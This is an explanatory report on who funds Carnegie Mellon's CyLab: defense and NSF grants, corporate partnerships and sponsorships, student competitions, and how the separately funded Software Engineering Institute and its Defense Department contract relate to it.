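# Who funds Carnegie Mellon's CyLab: companies, federal agencies and the Software Engineering Institute

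## What is CyLab, and which federal agencies have paid for it?

CyLab is the security and privacy institute of Carnegie Mellon University, a private research university in Pittsburgh. The university founded it in 2003 to bring together the computer security work already under way in several of its schools. Its researchers study cryptography, online scams, privacy in household devices, the security of robots and attacks on AI systems, among other subjects. Lorrie Cranor, a professor of computer science and of engineering and public policy, was its director in November 2026, when CyLab's *Applications open for CMU Ph.D. programs in cybersecurity and privacy* (2026) appeared. Cranor succeeded Douglas Sicker, who had been interim director since September 2017, according to Carnegie Mellon.

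Two other parts of the university also work on cybersecurity and are easy to confuse with CyLab. According to Maderer (2019) in *Cybersecurity Stars*, the CERT Division of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) develops cybersecurity technology for the Department of Defense, and the Information Networking Institute trains security professionals through master's degrees. Some federal awards that at first appear to be CyLab's belong to the Information Networking Institute.

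In EdScoop's *Carnegie Mellon U. names new director of security and privacy institute*, Cranor described CyLab as "kind of an umbrella organization" for the university's security and privacy work. CyLab's 2024–25 review lists 41 core faculty, including one emeritus professor and three people due to start in 2026. Forty of them have a home elsewhere in the university, most often in Electrical and Computer Engineering, the Computer Science Department or the Software and Societal Systems Department. The exception is Corina Pasareanu, a principal systems scientist whose only listed home is CyLab. Doctoral students are also spread across departments, because Carnegie Mellon has no Ph.D. program devoted to security and privacy.

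CyLab also hires faculty through the university's departments. In 2024–25 it led the university's search for tenure-track security and privacy faculty for the first time, aiming to fill eight posts over several years. A committee with members from six departments read the applications and sent a short list to the departments that wanted to hire. The search led to the appointments of Joe Calandrino and Niloofar Mireshghallah, each jointly in two departments. An agency that funds a "CyLab professor" is therefore nearly always funding a member of an academic department too.

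### How money reaches the researchers

Most federal research money comes as a grant. A researcher, called the principal investigator, proposes a project to an agency. Reviewers judge the proposal, and the agency awards the university money to carry it out over a fixed period. The principal investigator runs the project and is responsible for it. When several universities share one grant, the amount reported in press releases is usually the total for all of them.

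Gifts come with fewer conditions. In the best-documented recent one, Carnegie Mellon doctoral student Seunghyun Lee donated the reward Google paid for reports of a series of bugs in its Chrome browser. The money went to picoCTF, the university's free online hacking competition for students, and Google matched it. The total of $462,000 was the largest donation in the competition's history. On a smaller scale, Carnegie Mellon University's *CyLab Fund*, a page for the university's 2026 day of giving, has a goal of ten donors.

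Companies, agencies and nonprofits can also pay a membership fee to join CyLab's Partners Program. A member of Congress can also persuade colleagues to include money for a particular university's work in a spending bill, and a federal agency then pays it out. The political case for this funding rests partly on local benefits. When CyLab opened, university and civic leaders hoped it would create jobs in the Pittsburgh region.

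CyLab redistributes some of this money within the university. In 2025 it gave more than $1 million in seed funding to 27 projects, or roughly $40,000 each. A committee of CyLab-affiliated faculty chose the projects. It looked for, among other things, projects with a good chance of winning follow-up money from government or industry, and unconventional ones that other funders might refuse. CyLab names one outside contributor, the Carnegie Bosch Institute, which paid part of the cost of two robotics projects. A small award can lead to a much larger federal grant, which can usually be traced to a department.

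### The founding money, 2002–2003

CyLab grew out of the Center for Computer and Communications Security, led by Pradeep Khosla, the head of Electrical and Computer Engineering. In October 2002, the university's newspaper, Carnegie Mellon News, reported in *Center Gets $35.5M for Cybersecurity Work* that the center would receive $35.5 million from the Department of Defense over five years. The plans included "self-securing" components, such as disk drives and network cards that would watch for intruders and defend themselves, along with security for wireless broadcasting and remote sensor networks. A 16-month master's program was to start in the fall of 2003.

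The same article contains two different accounts of how the center won the money. Stephen Cross, then director of the SEI, called it a grant and took it as proof of the researchers' standing. Mike Doyle, who represented part of the Pittsburgh area in the US House, spoke of having been able "to secure the necessary federal funds". Both accounts could be true, because Congress can add money to the defense budget with a recipient in mind and the Defense Department can then award it as a grant. It is unclear from the article how much open competition there was.

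A year later the university launched CyLab, with Khosla and Richard Pethia, the head of the SEI's CERT Coordination Center, as co-directors. It began with more than 50 researchers and 80 students. Carnegie Mellon University's launch report, *CyLab Aims to Ensure Safety, Privacy for All Computer Users*, credits Doyle with a central role in securing $2.5 million "last year" for the university's cybersecurity work and $6 million "this year" for CyLab. Doyle repeated both figures in Carnegie Mellon News' *CyLab Aims To Guarantee Global Cybersecurity* (November 2003). That article also reports that Carnegie Mellon had received $6.1 million through the Army Research Office, the Army's funder of outside research, for security research, development and education.

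The four sums add up to $50.1 million, but that total is almost certainly too high. The Army Research Office is part of the Department of Defense, so its $6.1 million could be an installment of the promised $35.5 million, which works out to $7.1 million a year. The $6.1 million is also close to the $6 million that Doyle claimed for the same year, and the two may be one payment, rounded differently. Doyle dated the $2.5 million to 2002, the year Doyle also took credit for the center's defense money.

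The $35.5 million was most likely a planned total, toward which Congress provided $2.5 million and then $6 million, with the Army Research Office paying out some or all of the money. If so, the university's notices account for about $8.5 million by the end of 2003, a quarter of the planned amount. This isn't explicit in any of the notices, however, and the Army may have made a separate grant on top of Doyle's appropriations.

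It is also not known whether the Defense Department ever paid the full $35.5 million. The 2002 article describes the funding in the future tense, and Congress votes defense money year by year, so a five-year total depends on later budgets. *Celebrating 15 Years of CyLab* (Lorenzo, 2019), the university's anniversary account, mentions only a $6.1 million grant from the Army Research Office as founding money. The 2002 figure is almost six times as large, but the lower one is safer to quote because the university reported it as money received.

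### Defense and intelligence agencies after 2003

CyLab's name is attached to two defense awards from 2013, but it shared the money with others. The first came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Defense Department's agency for ambitious, high-risk research. Bolkan reported in *Carnegie Mellon U, University of Pennsylvania Partner To Secure Commercial Tech* that DARPA gave CyLab and the University of Pennsylvania $3.9 million over four years. The project concerned the security of ordinary commercial equipment, such as routers and printers, that the armed forces buy and use in sensitive places. David Brumley, the CyLab researcher who spoke for the project, said that such products have many layers and that a weakness in any one of them can endanger the whole product. For instance, a vendor or a malicious employee might log in remotely with a default password. The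 team set out to map every point where an attacker could get in. The announcement does not include each university's share of the money.

The second award is much larger. In October 2013 the Army Research Laboratory, the Army's in-house research organization, formed an alliance with five universities: Penn State, which led it, Carnegie Mellon, Indiana University, and the University of California's campuses at Davis and Riverside. The alliance was to develop a science of security decisions, covering how a computer system under attack should change its own configuration and how the people who use, defend and attack such systems behave. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Joins Research Alliance To Improve Security of Computers and Networks* (2013) puts the funding at $23.2 million over five years, with $25 million more if the Army took up an option for another five. The combined figure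 of $48.2 million is easy to misquote, because it is the maximum for the whole alliance over ten years.

The announcement does not give Carnegie Mellon's share. An equal five-way split of the first five years' money would have given each university about $4.6 million, but there is no reason to think that the lead institution took only a fifth, and the Army laboratory's own scientists took part too. Cranor, who then ran CyLab's laboratory for usable privacy and security, led the Carnegie Mellon team, which concentrated on the human side of the problem. Unusually, the announcement describes the university's part of the project as "funded through CyLab", so of the later defense awards described here, this one has the best claim to count as CyLab money, at least in part. But one of the four investigators the university named, Coty Gonzalez, came from the Department of Social and Decision Sciences,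 and the announcement mentions no CyLab post for Gonzalez.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government systems, sponsored a small laboratory, or "lablet", that Carnegie Mellon opened in May 2014 to work on what the agency and its academic partners called the science of security. The other three lablets were at North Carolina State, Illinois and Maryland. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Opens Science of Security Lablet* (2014) describes two main lines of work at the Carnegie Mellon lablet. One was composability, which meant trying to build a large system from parts with known security properties without having to reanalyze the whole system. The other was modeling the behavior of attackers, operators and ordinary users.

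About 15 faculty members and about 20 postdoctoral researchers, technical staff and students took part. William Scherlis, the lablet's director, said all of the work was basic science "without any publication restrictions". That condition matters because the sponsor was an intelligence agency, but it did not affect who chose the research questions. The announcement does not include the amount of funding.

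Counting the lablet as part of CyLab's funding is a matter of judgment. Scherlis ran it from the Institute for Software Research, a department of the School of Computer Science, and its money went to faculty and students in several colleges. Neither Scherlis nor the co-principal investigator, Jonathan Aldrich, is among CyLab's 41 core faculty for 2024–25, but CyLab's review for that year lists both men's professional honors and appointments among its community's achievements. CyLab's boundaries are too unclear to settle the question, and a funding total would mean something different depending on whether it included the grant.

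### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder in this field, was an early funder of CyLab. In 2005, according to Lorenzo, it paid for MySecureCyberspace, a public education project that CyLab ran with the Information Networking Institute. The website offered practical advice and children's games, and it reached more than a million people.

NSF's central program for research has been Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, set up in 2011 to fund work on protecting computer systems while preserving privacy. Farnam Jahanian, now president of Carnegie Mellon, led the NSF directorate responsible for it at the time. In September 2024, CyLab hosted in Pittsburgh the meeting that the program holds every two years for NSF's grant holders in security and privacy, and Jahanian gave the opening remarks. More than 500 researchers attended, including over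 20 Carnegie Mellon faculty, and Alessandro Acquisti of the university's Heinz College was a co-chair.

A delegation of that size at a meeting for grant holders suggests that the program matters a good deal to the university's security researchers. The attendance is not a count of grants, because people also came to speak on panels or represent agencies and companies. Having a former NSF official as its head connects the university to the agency, but is not evidence of favorable treatment.

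The program has since become Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace, or SaTC 2.0. Through it, NSF supported a workshop on robot security and privacy that CyLab held in July 2025. CyLab announced a new research initiative on the subject at the workshop. NSF's support was for the workshop, and CyLab was still looking for partners and funders for the initiative when it published its review.

NSF also funds individual researchers early in their careers, though it is again hard to tell which awards count as CyLab funding. Aayush Jain, a core faculty member in the Computer Science Department, won an NSF Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) award in 2024–25. CyLab's review for the same year also reports an early-career award from the Department of Energy to Carlee Joe-Wong, an electrical engineer who is not on the core list. Carnegie Mellon University's *NSF CAREER Awards Support Wide-Ranging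 Research at CMU* (2026) reports that eleven of the university's faculty members won CAREER awards for projects beginning in 2026. That count covers the entire university and includes projects far from security, so it cannot be used as a CyLab figure.

The most exact recent figure is the $1,067,309 listed in NSF's award record, *SFS AI+Cybersecurity*, for August 15, 2025 to July 31, 2028, or about $360,000 a year. The recipient is Carnegie Mellon University, and the principal investigator is Dena Haritos Tsamitis, who directs the Information Networking Institute. The award funds scholarships for master's students in information security, or in AI engineering combined with information security. It renews the university's part in the federal CyberCorps Scholarship for Service program, which Carnegie Mellon has belonged to since 2001.

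Lybrand explains in *Dr. Dena Haritos Tsamitis Secures $1 Million NSF Award* (2025) that students receive full tuition and a stipend for living expenses. In return, they must work in a government cybersecurity post for as long as the scholarship lasted. More than 260 Carnegie Mellon graduates have completed the program. To take part, the university needs a federal designation as a center of academic excellence in cybersecurity, so the award depends on an approved curriculum as well as a good proposal. The $1 million pays for training future government employees, not for research, and it does not appear to be CyLab's money. It could easily be miscounted as CyLab research income because Haritos Tsamitis is on CyLab's core faculty list and was its founding director of education.

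NSF has since widened the program. In July 2026 it announced the first awards under a new version, the CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service, for projects that train students both to use AI to defend networks and to build AI systems that can withstand attack. Carnegie Mellon's current award, made a year earlier, already combined the two subjects.

The growth of that one program is weak evidence about CyLab's other federal funding. Discussing the scholarships' renewal in September 2025, Haritos Tsamitis alluded to "the many challenges currently facing academic institutions". It is unclear whether those challenges have included canceled or reduced grants for CyLab's researchers. The current scale of defense funding is also unclear. The DARPA and Army awards described above date from 2013, so they don't show what either agency pays CyLab faculty in 2026.

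### Why the grants do not add up to a budget

CyLab does not appear to publish a budget. It lists annual reviews from 2018–19 to 2025–26. The 2024–25 review covers prizes, papers, new faculty, conferences and student competitions at length. It gives the seed funding total, the $462,000 gift and the price of sponsoring picoCTF, but no figure for the institute's income or spending and no breakdown by federal, corporate and private money.

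Adding up every grant to the 41 core faculty would not give a clear measure of CyLab's funding. A professor of electrical engineering may hold one grant on network security and another on something unrelated, and the total would include both. The public record of an NSF award lists the university and the principal investigator, but it need not show whether CyLab handled any of the money. Research centers complicate the count further, because CyLab says it runs some of the university's security and privacy centers directly, while others are independent and only work with it.

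The sums also measure different things. The $23.2 million from the Army was for five universities and a government laboratory, the $3.9 million from DARPA was for two universities, and the NSF's $1,067,309 pays for students' tuition and living costs. Each covers a different span of years. Estimating how much of CyLab's income each agency provides would require the university's internal accounts, with each award divided by institution and year and marked according to whether CyLab administered it. The public record shows that the Defense Department, the Army, DARPA and NSF have all paid for work at CyLab, and that the NSA has paid for work close to it, but not what share of CyLab's income any of them provides.

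## What do companies pay CyLab for, and what do they receive?

CyLab publishes far more about what companies get from it than about what they pay. A company can become a member of the institute, sponsor one of its research initiatives, fund an individual professor or sponsor student contests. Startups and investment firms have their own network. Some companies combine several of these arrangements, and some arrangements give them much more say over the research than others.

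Companies can fund research at Carnegie Mellon University in several ways. An unrestricted gift supports a professor's research in general, and the professor decides how to spend it. Under a sponsored research agreement, the company chooses the project and the deliverables, and faculty do the work, typically over a nine-month academic year. The university also has more than 100 centers and institutes that companies can join or affiliate with. A member pays for a continuing relationship with a group of researchers rather than a particular project. CyLab's Partners Program is this kind of membership.

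### Joining the Partners Program

Companies, government agencies and nonprofits join by working out a plan with CyLab's partnerships office, which Michael Lisanti heads. Partnerships have two levels, base and strategic. CyLab's 2024–25 review lists strategic partners and sponsors under a single heading, so a company that pays for a research initiative probably counts as strategic. The review doesn't include the fee for either level or a breakdown of benefits by level.

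Members get access to CyLab's research, direct contact with its faculty, invitations to events such as the annual conference, and a way to meet students they might hire. They can also help define research initiatives on subjects "directly relevant to a company's business". The review lists four such subjects: AI-driven cyber operations, blockchains and cryptocurrencies, digital public infrastructure in Africa, and robotics. Helping define initiatives gives a company the most influence, because it can argue for its priorities before the researchers settle on theirs.

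Members most likely see CyLab's research earlier than the public does and get a chance to question the people doing it. CyLab calls members' access to its research "exclusive", which is hard to take literally because its researchers publish many papers that anyone can read, including 13 at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium.

At the October 2023 conference, according to CyLab, partners could hear more than 40 talks by faculty and students over three days, on subjects from generative AI to hardware security. The program also included three student poster sessions, a tour of the biometrics laboratory and a gala. Representatives of four partners explained what they valued. Ilyas Iyoob of Kyndryl, which runs computer systems for other companies, said that most of CyLab's topics end up in use in industry. Max Wandera of Eaton, which makes electrical equipment, came to spot trends and said the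 students worked on things that Eaton's staff "don't think about on a day-to-day basis". Jose Romero-Mariona of Raytheon, the weapons maker, liked meeting the other partners. Tim Vidas of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, praised the mix of disciplines.

CyLab chose these comments for its own magazine, so they don't show how satisfied members are. They are better evidence of what members pay for. None of the four mentioned a patent or software that their company had received.

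CyLab's two reviews and one company's announcement identify eleven corporate partners. The 2024–25 review names Amazon Web Services, AT&T, Cisco, Infineon, Nokia Bell Labs, Rolls-Royce and Siemens as partners that gave money to the student hacking team. Kyndryl, Raytheon and Eaton were partners in 2023. Aryaka, a networking and security company, announced that it had signed on as a strategic partner. This list may omit partners that gave nothing to the hacking team and include 2023 partners that have since left.

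Comparing these eleven with the 50 companies that had signed up to fund CyLab when it opened in 2003 therefore doesn't show that corporate support has collapsed. *Security R&D Group Forms*, in the technology magazine eWeek, named four of the 50: Microsoft, General Motors, Hewlett-Packard and Intel. At least two of these have continued to support individual researchers connected with CyLab. Microsoft funded a fellowship in 2023–24, and Intel has given awards to junior faculty.

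### Sponsoring a research initiative

Membership gives a company access to CyLab as a whole, while an initiative sponsor funds one research program with its own directors and agenda. A company can make both commitments together, as Aryaka did when it became a strategic partner and a founding sponsor of the Future Enterprise Security Initiative.

That initiative aims to make complex security tools available to organizations of every size. Its co-directors are Lujo Bauer and Vyas Sekar, both professors of electrical and computer engineering. Amazon is another founding sponsor. Some of the money supports students, including those who worked on a study of network attacks planned by AI models.

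Aryaka gave several reasons for joining CyLab, some more public-spirited than others. Its chief executive, Matt Carter, cited Carnegie Mellon's academic reputation, the spread of CyLab's AI research across departments, and the university's influence on public policy in Aryaka's *Company Will Advance Research in Threat Mitigation Techniques*. The company also expected the sponsorship to connect it with students, academics and other companies. The trade publication The Fast Mode reported that Renuka Nadkarni, the chief product officer, wanted to develop security techniques with CyLab and release them as open source, so anyone could use and modify the code. This would give small businesses strong tools despite the shortage of security staff. Aryaka also planned to offer students mentorship and internships, which would let the company try out possible employees.

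Amazon was a founding sponsor of CyLab's first initiative, on the security and privacy of internet-connected devices, and in September 2026 it joined a new one on autonomous cyber defense. CyLab's announcement of that deal (2026) has the clearest account of what an initiative sponsor receives: direct contact with the researchers, a chance to contribute "industry perspectives" on the direction of the research, and a part in the initiative's technical advisory activities. This gives a sponsor less control than a sponsored research agreement, which lets a company choose the project and deliverables. How much less depends on how often the directors follow the sponsor's advice.

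### Paying for individual researchers

A good deal of company money goes to specific professors. Of the 24 grants CyLab featured in its 2023–24 review, seven came directly from technology companies: two each from Google and Amazon, and one each from Apple, Cisco and Microsoft. Two more came from university centers named after IBM and the accounting firm PwC. Federal agencies provided 12. The review doesn't include the amounts, and one federal grant may be worth several company awards, so these counts measure only how common company funding is among CyLab's researchers.

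The projects vary in how closely they match the funder's business. Amazon paid Corina Pasareanu to work on proving that cryptographic software has no timing side channels, which are leaks that let an attacker work out a secret from how long a calculation takes. Amazon has a direct interest in this because it runs other people's software in its data centers. It also gave an award to Lei Li for research on simultaneous interpretation between languages, which has little to do with security. Apple's money for Li is listed only as a research gift.

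Foundations also fund CyLab this way. In November 2023 Craig Newmark Philanthropies announced a $250,000 gift for CyLab's work on security and privacy labels for internet-connected devices. Lorrie Cranor and Yuvraj Agarwal lead that research, which aims to give shoppers a standard label to check before buying a smart speaker or camera. The foundation specified what the gift was for, but it doesn't sell such devices.

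Cranor's full title is Director and Bosch Distinguished Professor in Security and Privacy Technologies, named after the German engineering company. A donor usually endows a named professorship with one large gift, which the university invests, and the income helps to pay for the professor's salary or research. The donor can't withdraw the money if it dislikes the results, so a professorship normally gives a company less leverage than a renewable contract, but more prestige. Cranor's title alone doesn't show how much Bosch gave or on what terms.

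A postdoctoral fellowship at Carnegie Mellon is also named after the Carnegie Bosch Institute, which contributed to CyLab's 2025 seed funding. Lisa Masserova, a cryptography researcher who finished a doctorate in September 2024, took up one of these fellowships. Like Cranor, core faculty member Marios Savvides has a company's name in his job title. He directs CyLab's biometrics center and is the Bossa Nova Robotics Professor of Artificial Intelligence.

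### Reaching students

Sponsorship of the picoCTF competition starts at $10,000, according to CyLab. For that, a sponsor gets its logo on the competition's sponsor page, a summary report and joint promotion. For $50,000 or more, a sponsor can fund a scoreboard for a particular group of competitors and set up prizes. The $462,000 gift from a student and Google was worth about 46 sponsorships at the base price. Sponsors get to advertise to people early in their careers, and picoCTF's practice site has more than 800,000 active users.

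Companies can also support CyLab Security Academy, whose sponsors include Cisco, the blockchain company Ripple and two federal agencies. A sponsor can pay for a program or a learning path, or arrange several years of support. The academy discusses financial details privately, but it states publicly that it keeps full control over its teaching material and over how it recognizes sponsors.

The seven partners that funded the hacking team were paying for something closer to recruitment. In 2025 the team beat 115 others in a contest run by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. It was the team's fourth win in as many years. Students had to design a secure satellite television system and then break into their rivals' designs. The contest focuses on embedded systems, the computers inside other products. Infineon makes chips for such products, Siemens makes industrial equipment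 and Rolls-Royce makes engines, so all three have an obvious use for students with these skills.

Few of CyLab's new doctoral graduates went to its corporate partners in 2024–25, the only year for which the review gives a usable list. The list names 13 graduates and gives the next job for 11 of them. Seven went to universities or research institutes, two to Amazon Web Services, one to Apple and one to Meta. The list leaves out master's students and undergraduates, whom companies may find easier to recruit.

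Amazon is the clearest example of a company that works with CyLab in many ways at once. It sponsors initiatives, helped to fund the hacking team, and has made awards to at least three researchers, most recently the cryptographer Aayush Jain in 2025. In October 2025, Amazon and the university launched an AI research hub that pays for doctoral fellowships, joint research and workshops. One of Amazon's two new recruits, Chi Zhang, had Pasareanu as a co-advisor. Amazon's engineers can therefore know a researcher's work well before they make an offer. The grant to Pasareanu didn't necessarily lead to the hire, since a large employer would recruit some of these graduates anyway.

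Companies can also buy training from CyLab for executives and working professionals, either in open courses or in programs designed for one client. Subjects include AI security, biometrics and online crime.

### Startups and investors

Young companies and the firms that invest in them pay to join the CyLab Venture Network. Startups get access to researchers and students, help with publicity, and introductions to investors and large companies. By its second year the network had 29 startups. Two investment firms, 412 Venture Fund and DataTribe, were investor partners and provided mentoring.

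The network also benefits CyLab's larger partners. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CyLab Venture Network connects researchers domain experts to support cybersecurity startups*, Lisanti called it a direct reaction to high industry demand to work with the university's security startups. A big company might buy from a startup that CyLab already knows, or acquire it.

CyLab's *Cyber Innovators Connect to bring together cybersecurity leaders, startups, and investors* (2026) describes an event planned for September 16, 2026, where seven startups from the network were due to pitch to the heads of information security at Carnegie Mellon, Airbnb and the toolmaker Kennametal. DataTribe and another investment firm, Dreamit, sponsored the event, and each supplied a moderator. The keynote paired Bauer with Eli Fisher, a product strategist at Amazon Web Services, who was to discuss the company's autonomous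 security product. CyLab had announced Amazon's latest sponsorship one day earlier. The event notice doesn't give the sponsors' fees or the terms of Amazon's appearance, but a sponsor clearly gains an audience of possible customers.

Some ties are less commercial. Theori, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon alumni, belongs to the network. Its hackers and the university's students competed together on the team that won the 2025 contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference.

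### Who may use the results?

eWeek reported that, at CyLab's launch in 2003, companies that provided high levels of funding were to have rights to the intellectual property it developed. The aim was to get new technology onto the market quickly. These rights could mean owning a patent outright, holding an exclusive license that keeps competitors from using the invention, or holding a nonexclusive license, which lets the company use the invention while the university remains free to license it to others. Either of the first two would give a funder control over the results of university research, while a nonexclusive license would be more like a discount on using them.

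Recent sponsors have emphasized open source instead. CyLab expects the technology from the autonomous defense initiative to be open source, and companies may adapt parts of it privately for their own systems and data. Aryaka described a similar aim for the Future Enterprise Security Initiative. Since a sponsor's competitors can then use the same code without paying, the sponsor's return has to come from knowing the researchers, understanding the tools earlier, and having some influence over which problems the researchers address.

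The emphasis has changed since 2003, but the rules may not have changed for all of CyLab's work. An expectation about one initiative doesn't bind a professor who signs a separate research contract with a company. These contracts normally have their own clauses on patents, confidential data, and how long a sponsor may review a paper before publication. A company could sponsor an open-source initiative and also pay for private research at the same university.

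CyLab's researchers have also commercialized their work without handing it to a corporate member. Norman Sadeh's group developed Privacy Label Wiz, a tool that helps app developers describe how they handle personal data. The public can use it for noncommercial purposes, and developers can get commercial licenses. Earlier, Sadeh and several colleagues founded Wombat Security Technologies to sell anti-phishing products based on their research at Carnegie Mellon. The security company Proofpoint bought Wombat in 2018 for $225 million.

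## How is CyLab tied to the Software Engineering Institute?

CyLab and the SEI shared leaders and researchers when CyLab opened in 2003. The links that can be documented today are looser. SEI staff and campus faculty occasionally work together, and until 2025 CyLab and the SEI shared a floor in a university building. Their funding is separate. The SEI works mainly for the Department of Defense under one very large contract, and none of that contract's value should be counted as CyLab's.

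### What a federally funded research center may do

The SEI was founded in December 1984 as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). A university, nonprofit or company runs an FFRDC for the government under a long-term contract. FFRDCs are meant to meet lasting research needs that an agency's own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as well.

The federal purchasing rule *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* gives these centers unusual access to sensitive government data and the confidential data of government suppliers. In return, a center must work in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. A center that had examined several companies' software for the Pentagon would have an advantage if it then bid against them. A companion rule, *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, therefore bars a center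 from competing with outside organizations when a federal agency requests proposals, unless the job is running such a center.

The ban need not cover the rest of the parent organization, so a CyLab professor can normally compete for federal work that the SEI can't bid for, even though both belong to Carnegie Mellon. The rules also require a center inside a larger organization to be an identifiable, separate operating unit, so the SEI must be kept distinct from the rest of the university. A 2025 overhaul of the purchasing rules puts the provisions on these centers in a new subpart, 35.4, of *FAR Part 35* (2025).

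A center like the SEI may work for others besides its sponsor, within limits set by the sponsoring agreement, and the SEI does some work for companies. According to its *Work with Us*, the SEI offers firms that fund its research early access to results, much as CyLab does for its partners. Members of the SEI's cyber intelligence consortium have included PNC Bank and American Express. A company that pays "Carnegie Mellon" for cybersecurity research may therefore be paying the SEI.

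The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's senior research office, sponsors the SEI. The Air Force administers the contract from Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts. Other government agencies that want research from the SEI must also use the Air Force contracts, and the SEI and its customer must agree on a work plan for each project. Contract records can therefore list the Air Force as the buyer when the work was for another agency.

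### The 2025 contract

The Defense Department renewed the contract on June 23, 2025. Its notice, reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* (2025), gives a ceiling of $1,500,941,451 for work through June 30, 2030. The department chose to deal only with Carnegie Mellon and did not seek competing bids. The government committed $416,000 at the time of the award and can place orders up to the ceiling over the life of the contract.

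HigherGov's *Software Engineering Institue Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2025), a commercial database's copy of the award notice, lists the same contract at a much higher value, $3,206,869,052. This most likely includes a second five-year term, which the government has an option to buy. The second term would then be worth about $1.7 billion, a believable increase of 14% over the first. Neither notice explains the difference, however, so $1.5 billion is the safer figure for the period to 2030.

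The previous five-year term had a higher ceiling of $2.7 billion, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*. A ceiling limits orders without guaranteeing them, and the SEI's actual income has been well below both ceilings, so the lower figure does not mean that its funding has nearly halved.

The SEI brought in $165.3 million in the year to June 2025, up 11% from $148.8 million the year before, according to the audited accounts in Carnegie Mellon University's *From Investment to Impact* (2025). The 2025 figure was 30% of the university's income from sponsored projects. If the SEI spent up to its new ceiling, it would average about $300 million a year, nearly twice its recent income.

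The university's accounts don't list CyLab separately. Federal grants to its professors presumably fall under the $361.7 million in "other grants and contracts", along with grants to researchers across the rest of the university. The SEI has its own line. Including SEI revenue in an estimate of CyLab's funding would make the estimate useless, because the SEI takes in $1 million, roughly the size of CyLab's 2025 seed fund, in a little over two days.

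The separation also has drawbacks for the SEI. In the fall of 2025 it laid off 75 people, a tenth of its workforce. Higher Ed Dive reported that Theresa Mayer, the university's vice president for research, blamed changing federal priorities and the SEI's "unique financial structure", and said the SEI had been unable to absorb the costs. Only weeks earlier, the university's president had described the university's overall finances as strong. CyLab was searching for eight new faculty members at the time of the layoffs. The SEI's layoffs and its contract are therefore both poor evidence of how well funded CyLab is.

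### How close the two were at the start

In 2003, CyLab's main link to the SEI was the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), whose director, Richard Pethia, was one of CyLab's two founding co-directors. CERT/CC has handled software vulnerabilities and security incidents since 1988, when it grew out of the response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disrupted much of the early internet.

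CyLab's opening team included people from CERT/CC as well as from three of the university's schools, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The headcount announced at the launch therefore wasn't purely academic and can't be compared directly with today's list of core faculty.

CERT/CC had a view of attacks as they happened, which campus researchers would have found hard to get elsewhere. It received reports of more than 114,000 incidents in the first nine months of 2003. It also worked with the Department of Homeland Security on US-CERT, the government's new center for coordinating responses to attacks.

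The SEI had its own reasons for wanting the connection. When the Defense Department promised money for CyLab's predecessor in 2002, Stephen Cross, the SEI's director, told Carnegie Mellon News that for the SEI's network security program to stay current, it was "absolutely mandatory that we collaborate with leading researchers in the world". Cross added that those researchers were in the new campus center, which was due to draw on staff from the SEI and CERT/CC. He was making a judgment about what good research needed, and nothing in the article suggests that the Defense Department had made collaboration a condition of the SEI's contract.

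### What joins them now

CyLab no longer has a co-director from CERT/CC. It gave seed money to 27 projects in 2025, and their investigators are listed with posts in academic departments, the Robotics Institute or CyLab itself. None is listed with a post at the SEI. The list could leave out secondary appointments, but at least a few SEI researchers would probably appear on it if they regularly took part in CyLab's internal projects.

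SEI staff do work with other parts of the university. The SEI says it often collaborates with faculty at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, including on a network defense project with campus researchers and the Florida Institute of Technology. Gregory Touhill, who became director of the SEI's CERT Division in 2021, has taught at Heinz College, the university's school of information systems and public policy.

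A more recent example is a prototype AI system for military intelligence planning, developed by Major Gabrielle Nesburg. Carnegie Mellon credits SEI staff with supporting its development and two Heinz College professors, Anand Rao and Ramayya Krishnan, with helping to refine the research. A professor's department and the SEI can work together without CyLab, though a project like this could be mistaken for a CyLab one because CyLab also draws faculty from Heinz College.

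The clearest recent connection is that CyLab and the SEI shared the second floor of the Collaborative Innovation Center, a university building in Pittsburgh. In the summer of 2025 the SEI moved out of its part, and CyLab took over the entire floor. Cranor planned to use the space for conference rooms, offices for new faculty and desks for their students, and was considering removing walls to join the old and new areas.

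The move shows that the two had been neighbors and that CyLab was expanding. It doesn't show that they had fallen out, or that they had shared projects or budgets, since unrelated groups often share a university building. Cranor didn't give the SEI's reason for leaving, and although the layoffs came soon afterward, it is not known whether the SEI was already trying to save money on space. The move probably makes collaboration slightly harder, because researchers on the same floor can meet without arranging to.

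### The SEI's work on AI security

The SEI has its own substantial AI security program. In 2023 it set up the AI Security Incident Response Team, which applies the CERT/CC model to AI. People can report weaknesses in AI systems, or attacks on them, to the team, which analyzes the problem and works on a response. *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team* (Lucariello, 2023) reports that Paul Nielsen, the SEI's director, argued that AI needed a coordination center.

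Coordination is useful because a flaw in one AI model can affect many products built on it by different companies, and no single company may know about all of them. It also differs from most of CyLab's work. A professor who finds a new way to attack a model will usually want to publish a paper, while a response team has to get the right people to fix a particular flaw, sometimes before the public hears of it.

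The incident team was in its second year when the Defense Department renewed the SEI's contract. The Software Engineering Institute (2025) and Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* both presented the team as one of the SEI's achievements, and neither announcement mentions CyLab. Since 2020, the SEI has also led a national program on how to build dependable AI systems for military and intelligence use. The program's sponsor is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

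In February 2024, the Software Engineering Institute announced a white paper with OpenAI on how to test language models for cybersecurity. The paper recommended using realistic scenarios as well as factual questions. A model might know what an attack is, for instance, but be unable to carry out or stop one on a real network. CyLab researchers have pursued a similar question in their study of network attacks planned by AI models, but that similarity doesn't make the two efforts a joint project.

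On September 21, 2026, the SEI announced a broader plan in *SEI Defines Framework for National Security Cyber Research*. The plan is a list of research priorities, not a grant program or a new technology. According to SoS-VO, a website for researchers in the science of security, the plan is meant to strengthen national security missions. The announcement opens by noting that foreign governments' hackers have gained access to critical infrastructure and that new AI tools have arrived.

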